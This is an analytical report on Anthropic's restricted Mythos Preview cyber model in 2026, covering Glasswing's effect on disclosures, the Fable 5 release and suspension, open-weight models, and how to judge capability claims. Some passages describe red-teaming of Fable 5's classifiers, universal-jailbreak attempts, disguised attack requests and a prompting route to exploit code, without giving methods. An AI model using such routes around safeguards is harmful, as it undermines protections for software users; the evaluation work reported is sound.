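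However, this evidence covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within about a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. That is more than the 89,749 CVE entries that Lbath and colleagues counted from all sources in the first ten months of the year. Many of these flaws may be in internal systems that never get CVE entries, but there could also be a long queue of unfixed flaws that the repair-time measurements miss.

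### Were the partners' users safer?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not fall. Both before the launch and in the two months after it, the partners together published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because firms publish more of them. For example, if firms publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six, the share is 1.5%. If firms then publish 800 and attackers still exploit six, the share halves without any reduction in attacks.

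Some of this dilution is almost automatic. Companies often learn about a flaw because someone is already attacking it, whereas scanners usually find flaws that attackers weren't using. Adding many scanner-found flaws lowers the share of known flaws that are exploited, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

The numbers are also small. In the main comparison period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction.

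Publishing so many flaws didn't lead to an obvious wave of attacks, which is still good news. A real reduction in attacks might take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already found most of the secret flaws they used that summer. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and Mosk had no way to observe who did.

### How well does the comparison hold up?

The size of the effect depends a lot on which firms the partners are compared with and which other factors the calculation accounts for. These are Mosk's estimates, converted to percentages where necessary.

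| Comparison | Estimated effect on partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% more |
| Same, allowing partners their own long-term trend | About 100% more |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | About 90% more |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February 2026 | About 60% more |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | About 40% more |
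| All Chinese firms, pretending the launch was in April 2025 | 3% fewer, or no real difference |

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest and best-funded technology companies as partners, and they might have been finding flaws at an increasing rate anyway. The last row checks this with a *placebo test*, which pretends that the launch happened a year earlier. If the partners had already been pulling ahead of Chinese firms, this test should also have shown an effect, and it didn't. The two groups had not clearly diverged in the months just before access, and the result doesn't depend on any single partner. These checks deal well with long-standing differences between the groups, but they don't rule out the effects of something else that changed for the partners in spring 2026.

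There is little sign that China tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, which would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the partners look better. The rules date from 2021. They require vendors in China to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and they bar anyone from publishing the details before a fix is ready. Monthly published vulnerabilities in Chinese products rose from 157 before the launch to 193 after it. Independent organisations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, published about the same share of these as before. Mosk acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

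A bigger problem is that Chinese firms also lacked the other leading American models. Mosk tried to account for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, by estimating a separate effect for the partners from that month on. This cut the effect of Mythos Preview to about 60%. That figure may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the calculation probably attributed some of its effect to Opus 4.6. (The main estimate may also be slightly too low, since it treats March as a month without access.) But the 60% figure may instead be too high, because the calculation has no separate effect for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of the launch, or for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed in June.

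The comparison with 26 large firms outside China avoids this problem, because those firms could generally buy the same public models as the partners. It is probably the best guide to what Mythos Preview added, and it gives a much smaller effect of about 40%. The evidence for this effect is weaker, as it passes one of Mosk's two tests of statistical significance but narrowly fails the other at the usual 5% level. The comparison also stops in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the partners' lead over Chinese firms was smaller in the early months too. Anthropic did not name every organisation it gave access to, and some of the 26 may have been among them, which would make the estimate too low.

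None of the checks separates the model's effect from that of the free credits or the attention that came with it. A security team with a large computing budget and senior executives asking about progress would probably find more flaws with any good model. The 40% is therefore an estimate of the effect of being in Glasswing, and the model's own contribution could be much smaller.

Disclosures can also rise without an increase in discoveries. A company that used to fix its own bugs quietly might start giving each one a CVE entry, as Mozilla has begun to do for memory-safety bugs. Mosk's test for a backlog of old flaws wouldn't detect this, because the newly published flaws could be recent. On the other hand, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public record doesn't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software.

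### What happened to outside researchers?

Outside researchers who report flaws for bounties did not get Mythos Preview, so those who specialised in the partners' code were competing with security teams that had a better tool.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and were just as likely as before to report something in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they faced less competition.

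The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code each reported, on average, about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. That is a 57% drop, but it removes few reports because most of these researchers reported flaws only occasionally. Their reports on that code had also been drifting down relative to other researchers' during 2025, so part of the drop may have had nothing to do with Mythos Preview.

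Meanwhile, outsiders as a group reported far more flaws in the partners' code. The average partner published 18 externally reported vulnerabilities a month before access and 54 after it. Reports from people with no credits in 2024 quadrupled, while reports involving people with credits that year roughly doubled. The 57% therefore reflects specialists losing ground to other researchers, many of them newcomers, rather than a lack of flaws left for outsiders to find.

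Lbath and colleagues found that people who had never been credited before accounted for 70% of the credits in CVE entries in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. These newcomers may well have been using public AI models. If so, the specialists faced competition from them as well as from the partners' own teams.

Mosk didn't measure what researchers earned, and changes to bounty programmes don't settle the question. HackerOne paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March, before Glasswing launched, so the launch can't have caused the pause (news report cited in *MobileCybench*, 2026). GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its open-source programme in October amid similar complaints (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug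 Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). But OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000 in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The cuts seem to have more to do with the volume of AI-generated reports than with a few companies having a better model.

### How much of the gain depended on others not having it?

Most of the gap Mosk measured between partners and excluded firms reflects the ordinary usefulness of Mythos Preview and the resources that came with it, rather than its positional value, the value it had because others lacked it. If Anthropic had given the model to every software company on the same day, the gap would have shrunk, but the partners could still have found and fixed the same flaws.

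Exclusivity did matter in partners' competition with outside researchers. Suppose a partner uses the model to find and fix 60 flaws. If outside researchers had the model too, they might report 20 of those flaws first and collect $5,000 for each. All 60 flaws would still get fixed, so the partner's customers would be just as safe, but the partner would pay $100,000 in bounties. The $100,000 that the partner saves through exclusive access is positional value, meaning the partner gains it only because the researchers lose it.

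Keeping the model away from attackers also gave partners time to fix their software. But this delay helped excluded firms as well, since attackers couldn't use the model on their products. Partners might have won customers from rivals whose products seemed less secure, but Mosk has no data on sales or profits, and nobody appears to have measured this effect.

### Firms and projects without access

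Soon after the launch, MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* warned of "a two-tier Internet", in which large technology companies are fairly secure and everyone else is exposed. Chinese firms had the strongest reason to worry. They could use Chinese models, but one of the best, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score. Their products presumably still contain flaws that a stronger model would have found. Mosk did not test whether attackers switched to targeting these firms, so the harm from exclusion is plausible but unmeasured.

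The benefit of early access may also have been fairly brief. In August, about four months after Glasswing began, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight successor, GLM-5.3. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which it produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Oracle, which was not a named partner in April, was publishing more vulnerabilities than Google by the summer. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle was using Mythos Preview or something else.

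For the first six months, independent researchers had no access comparable to the partners'. Schneier on Security called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, so that people without a large employer could test both the software and the model. Anthropic's October scheme lets vetted individuals apply, but they still have to pay for the computing.

Owners of code seem to have gained the most from early access, probably because the people who find a flaw can hand it straight to the people who fix it. Lbath and colleagues found that the CVE entries vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while entries from third parties rose 1.6 times. For small open-source projects, access to a scanner may matter less than having people to fix what it finds. Anthropic scanned other people's projects and sent in the results, and maintainers fixed 25% of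 the reports that an outside firm had reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly.

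## What happened when withheld models were released?

While Mythos Preview was restricted, most people had to take its abilities largely on trust. A general release should let anyone try a model and see whether the warnings about it were justified. People have judged such warnings by OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But only the GPT-2 release gave the public everything the developer had held back. GPT-5.5 came from a rival developer, and Fable 5 was released without the hacking ability that people were arguing about.

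### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce convincing fake news, so it published only the smallest version in February 2019 and released larger ones over the next nine months. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

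| Version (parameters) | Released in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The largest version scored only 0.19 points higher for believability than the one already available, according to a Cornell University survey that OpenAI cited when it released the model. OpenAI gave the small difference as a reason for the release. Anyone who assumed in October that the withheld model was far more persuasive than the public one overestimated it, at least on this measure.

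By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some other developers, including the AI company Hugging Face, adopted a similar staged approach with their own models. Two master's students at Brown University decided against a staged release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair trained a full-sized copy of GPT-2 and published it before OpenAI released the original. Neither student had worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, which would otherwise have cost about $50,000. On most test datasets, the copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2. The students argued that delaying a release only works if the model is hard to copy.

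In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, though not that any had done so.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and misuse would have been hard to spot. Its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 1,000 came from GPT-2, about 50 of every 51 flagged posts would have been written by humans. OpenAI's finding also covered only the months before the full release, not what people did with the largest version afterwards.

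### Was GPT-2 a precedent for Mythos?

The two cases involve some of the same people and the same argument. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and others. Critics were already complaining about publicity in 2019. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied, in effect, that the field needed to practise handling high-stakes research before the stakes became high. This defence is reasonable, but it would apply even if GPT-2 was harmless.

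Anthropic had much better evidence for withholding Claude Mythos in 2026 than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote convincing text and speculate about how people might use it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* noted in April that Anthropic could point to particular flaws in widely used software. The Decoder quoted the developer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

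Mythos Preview was also much harder to copy than GPT-2, which two students could replicate within months using borrowed computing power. The developers who approached Mythos Preview's scores in 2026 were well-funded AI companies.

GPT-2 is a warning that a developer can overestimate how dangerous a model is or how long it will remain exclusive, but it can't show whether Anthropic made either mistake. Its release was a clearer test of a developer's fears than any later one, because OpenAI published the whole model without safeguards and anyone could try to do what OpenAI had feared.

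### GPT-5.5 and the missing catastrophe

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Project Glasswing began, and the AI Security Institute soon found that it performed about as well as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

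Some people then argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They reasoned that the public could use an equally good model and no cyber catastrophe had followed.

The public didn't get everything the evaluators had tested, which is one problem with this argument. OpenAI put more guardrails on the public model than on the version for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The ExploitGym results showed that a criminal with a normal account had a much less useful model than the one in the charts, unless they got around the safeguards.

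The comparison with Mythos Preview was also out of date because, as Epoch AI pointed out, it often relied on results for the weaker checkpoint. If the version that Glasswing partners used was much better at writing exploits, a quiet month after GPT-5.5's release is weaker evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released that version.

Rob Wiblin added in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that attackers may be slow to adopt new tools and that most breaches may still be undiscovered. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is concerned about risks from AI. He gave a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities.

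A period without a disaster is stronger evidence against a warning if the warning implied that a disaster was likely in that time. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic's warning is equally likely to be accurate or exaggerated. If it is accurate, releasing a similar model with safeguards has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster within two months. If it is exaggerated, the chance is 1%. After two months without a disaster, the probability that the warning was accurate falls from 50% to about 48%. If the 10% chance were 80% instead, the probability would fall to about 17%.

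Anthropic warned about these capabilities reaching developers who weren't committed to deploying them safely. OpenAI's release was guarded, so the absence of a catastrophe is better evidence against people who had predicted one within weeks than against Anthropic's warning.

But the replies are awkward for Anthropic, because if safeguards kept GPT-5.5 from causing harm, perhaps they would have done the same for Mythos Preview in April. Wiblin thought this was probably right and that broad access with very cautious guardrails would have been fine.

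Wiblin also withdrew his own claim, made a few days after the launch, that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had reasoned that the model could find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system, that the best state hacking groups could do the same, and that those groups can get into almost any ordinary device. He later noted that iPhones are especially hard to break into, and that a model that finds flaws can't necessarily link enough of them together to get in. He had clearly believed more about Mythos than the evidence supported, but he based the claim on what Anthropic published, so it's hard to say how much the restriction itself contributed.

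### How Claude Fable 5 handled cyber requests

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use for cyber work, but with new safety classifiers. When these detected a request related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

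The company deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block nearly all harmful requests, even though they would also block some harmless ones. In its tests, which did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks. An outside partner sent single requests for help with attacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

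A *universal jailbreak* is a way around a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. Testers in a bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. It also began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days to investigate attacks.

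### Why the public still couldn't test the disputed ability

When someone asked Fable 5 to write an exploit, its classifiers would normally pass the request to Opus 4.8. Suppose a tester gives 100 exploit tasks to Fable 5 and the classifiers pass 95 to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 can do 10% of such tasks and the unrestricted model can do 60%, the tester will see about 12 or 13 successes and may conclude that Fable 5 is hardly better than the older model.

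The user can see when Opus 4.8 has taken over, so the tester could choose to count only the other five tasks. The results would be weak evidence of how the model would do on the rest, because those five looked least like hacking to the classifiers.

Bloomberg headlined its report on the launch *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public could at least test the model's other abilities. Writing an exploit requires understanding code well, so strong results on difficult programming work made Anthropic's cyber claims somewhat more believable, but couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 was as good at defeating a browser's defences as Anthropic said.

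The safeguards also limited what ordinary defenders gained. Fable 5's classifiers treated searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked much of it, so a small company that wanted its code checked would often have got Opus 4.8 instead. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that a capability "barely moves the needle" when only 200 organisations have it, and that defenders could keep up with attackers once everyone could use such a model to check their own code. That may well be true of a model without such restrictions.

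### The suspension in June

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and calls the order a misunderstanding.

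According to Anthropic's later, fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

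Anthropic trained another classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government shut off a model over something a much weaker model could do. The comparison is some of the best evidence that the Mythos family's reputation made people overestimate a particular result. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and officials may have worried less about those few flaws than about what else the method might make possible.

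On 22 June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described as a rival to Mythos that drew far less fanfare and political resistance. GPT-5.5-Cyber was also restricted, so restricting a capable model isn't enough by itself to cause alarm. The government may have been more concerned about Fable 5 because the public could use it, or because relations with Anthropic were already bad. A second model of the same kind is also less surprising than the first.

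### Gary Marcus's complaint and Anthropic's reply

Some critics saw Fable 5's release as proof that the April warning had been a sales technique. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous, then sold it two months later after "tacking" on some guardrails. He noted that the company's valuation had jumped in between, and that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic. In his view, they had repeated the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

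Anthropic replied that the safeguards had changed. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It had planned since April to make a release once it had suitable safeguards.

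The timing still looks odd. On 2 June Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, nobody yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, after months of work on those safeguards. Nolan (2026) also noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

Anthropic had mostly kept the hacking ability out of the public version and was selling the model's skill at coding, science and office work, so Marcus was wrong to suggest that anyone could now buy what the company had called too dangerous. But the warning could have helped sell the product even if it was sincere. People had been hearing for two months about a model they couldn't use, and they were presumably more curious about its public version than they would have been about another Opus. There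 are no available figures on how many customers came for that reason.

The arrangement was still in place at the end of the year. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September with new security and privacy safeguards, according to *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026). In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again described one model with two sets of safeguards. By then, security professionals could apply to use the Mythos version, so more outsiders were in a position to test the disputed ability, though ordinary customers still could not.

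### Open-weight models catch up

People sometimes gain access to restricted models without permission. In 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering limited access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). News outlets also reported unauthorised access to Mythos. But a capable open-weight model matters more in the long run, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

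In July, open-weight models were still well behind the top US models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Barry found a gap of six to seven months when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

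Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then caught up with Mythos 5 on one kind of test. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new cyber ranges, which had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

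This comes closer than Fable 5 to a full release of the ability that Anthropic had restricted, but a model can be good at moving through a simulated network without being equally good at finding new flaws or writing browser exploits. It is also very recent. If the download leads to serious attacks, they may take months to prepare and longer to discover, so a lack of reported attacks in December would show very little.

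### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of the year, the expected wave of attacks didn't appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates from June to September without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even at the start of November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found.

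Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency's earlier caution may have concerned the narrower question of whether attackers were exploiting more software flaws. But the delay also shows that officials can take a couple of months to recognise a trend, which supports those who had warned against drawing strong conclusions from a quiet spring.

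The attacks differed from those Anthropic had described in April. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, mainly harming organisations that neglected basic precautions.

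The attacks support Anthropic's broad warning that AI would make hacking easier and that the capability would spread beyond careful developers. They offer little support for the more specific claim that a model like Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. Attackers don't need that ability to get in through old, unpatched flaws.

But simple attacks don't prove that the attackers had weak models. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Strong models don't need advanced methods when simple ones work. Some open models were also quite strong by then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of browser exploits, a month before the rise began.

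The attacks also show how little one company can achieve by withholding a model. Restricting Mythos Preview couldn't stop criminals from downloading someone else's model, and vetting customers doesn't help much if one of them, or someone with a stolen account, resells access. But the restriction could give defenders time. The record number of patches may have prevented some attacks, though nobody has an estimate of how many. If so, the more attacks the warning helped prevent, the more exaggerated it would look.

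The NCSC treats the newest models as a further danger. In December, about a week after describing attacks that used much more ordinary tools, it published a separate warning about the progress of frontier models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

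## How can outsiders judge a tool they cannot test?

None of the 2026 releases let ordinary customers try the hacking ability that Anthropic had withheld, so most people still have to judge it from what others publish. They can get a long way by asking these questions about any claim:

1. What exactly is the developer claiming?
2. Which version of the tool produced the result?
3. How much did the developer search, and what did that cost?
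4. What would a public tool have found for the same money?
5. Who checked that the findings were real and serious?
6. Who chose the examples?
7. How did the tool do on code that someone else chose?

Developers can answer most of these without giving away an unpatched flaw.

### Reading the claim closely

Claims often grow as people repeat them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described Mythos Preview as turning vulnerabilities it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Carlini and colleagues had reported a narrower result. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities, and Mozilla had already patched them. The exploits worked on a test program that imitates one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that protects the real browser. The figure of 181 also counted successful attempts, several of which could have used the same flaw.

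The result was still striking, because Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. But it didn't mean there were 181 ways to attack Firefox users.

Outsiders can't learn how often a tool succeeds from a claim that it "can" do something. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. That would be true if the model had succeeded only once on each product, however many attempts failed.

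A reader should find out which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, and what scaffold it ran in. In the spring, people who overlooked the version compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and thought the two were equal.

### Three striking flaws

Suppose an ordinary scanner finds a striking flaw in 0.2% of the projects it searches, and a much better scanner finds one in 2% of them. (Both rates are invented.) A developer announces a new scanner and describes three striking flaws it found. How strongly does this suggest the scanner is the better kind?

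It depends on how many projects the developer searched. When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them if the average is *λ*:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

In 1,000 projects, the ordinary scanner would find two striking flaws on average. It has a 13.5% chance of finding none, a 27.1% chance of finding one and a 27.1% chance of finding two, which leaves a 32.3% chance of finding at least three. The better scanner would find 20 on average, so it is almost certain to find at least three. The evidence therefore favours the better scanner by about 3 to 1.

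| Projects searched | Ordinary scanner finds at least three | Better scanner finds at least three | Evidence for the better scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.3% | Over 99.9% | About 3 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.115% | 32.3% | About 280 to 1 |

Someone who initially gave the scanner a 20% chance of being the better kind should raise that to about 44% if the developer searched 1,000 projects, and to about 99% if the developer searched 100.

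If the developer doesn't give the size of the search, and the reader thinks 100 and 1,000 are equally likely, the evidence is only about 4 to 1. Three examples from a search of unknown size are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than three from a search of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the developer found at least three striking flaws and described three of them. If the developer searched 1,000 projects and found exactly three, the evidence would favour the ordinary scanner by about 66,000 to 1, because the better scanner should have found around 20. Real evidence is never this decisive, because nobody knows the true rates and a developer can decide what counts as "striking" after seeing the results.

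Carlini and colleagues published some of the numbers a reader needs. In one test, they gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them worked. The researchers then described the two exploits they thought best showed its abilities. A reader can see that these two were chosen from at least 21 successes, and that the model's overall success rate was respectable.

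They also reported that after several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer but had failed to turn any of them into a working exploit. For closed-source browsers and operating systems, they mentioned successes but didn't say how many attempts these took.

Missing records are common in AI research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems built to do scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

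### What would the same money have found?

The fairest comparison in Anthropic's launch material was probably the one that used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests such software for bugs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 places where data enters these programs. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, with complete control of the program at the top.

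Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the lowest two steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two and a handful on the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs. Anthropic already used this collection for its regular tests, so it couldn't pick programs that suited the new model.

Equal numbers of runs don't mean equal costs, though. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much per token as Opus, so if both used similar numbers of tokens, one Mythos run cost as much as five Opus runs. To match the ten programs Mythos took control of, Opus would have needed to average two per pass over five passes. A model with that average would take control of none in a single pass 13.5% of the time, and Opus took control of none. This result doesn't rule out that Opus would have caught up for the same money, but it makes that unlikely, especially as Opus got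 past the second step only once.

It is harder to say for ordinary crashes. Five passes with Opus would find more crashes than one pass would, but many would be repeats.

### Who checked the findings?

The software's maintainers usually know best how much harm a flaw could do, though they may be reluctant to call their own software dangerous. In late August, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared maintainers' severity ratings with Claude's. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws he compared high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The security firms that Anthropic hired had agreed with Claude much more often than the maintainers did.

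Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it makes its assessment. That reasonably excuses the model, but the maintainers' figure, where there is one, is still the better count of serious flaws.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the reviewed findings were real, because Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, since Anthropic may mark an entry as withdrawn only because someone edited the report and gave it a new entry, and a duplicate can still be a real bug. Garrity's complaint that the totals don't match is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the list behind it showed 202.

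The list can also show whether other people were finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The company AISLE had found and fixed it well before Anthropic's report, so finding it evidently didn't require a withheld model.

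Results on code chosen by someone other than the tool's developer avoid many of these problems. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl. Anthropic would hardly have picked that scan as an example, which is part of why it is informative.

### Hash commitments step by step

A developer that can't yet publish a flaw can prove later that it already knew about it. Anthropic published more than a dozen hash commitments for this purpose in April. One concerned a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several customers' systems share one physical computer. The method works like this:

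1. Anthropic writes a report on the flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It puts the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In this case the fingerprint is 56 characters long and starts with b63304b2.
3. It publishes the fingerprint but keeps the file secret.
4. Once the flaw is fixed, it publishes the file. Anyone can put the file through SHA-3 and check that the fingerprints match.

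If Anthropic had changed even one comma in the meantime, the new fingerprint would look completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a fingerprint to the file, or to make two files with the same fingerprint. But if the file were short enough to guess, such as just the name of an operating system, an outsider could fingerprint the name of every operating system until one matched. A detailed technical report would be too hard to guess this way.

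Until the file is published, it "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues admit. After that, other people can follow its instructions to check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.

Even then, outsiders can't tell whether the model found the flaw without help. The documents behind Anthropic's current list include the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, but apparently no record of the search. Anthropic could also have committed to the complete logs, which would have let outsiders check later how many runs the model needed and what people told it during the search.

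Anthropic warns that the "date committed" on its list comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or published the fingerprint. A sceptic should therefore date the fingerprint by the earliest copy that someone outside the company saved.

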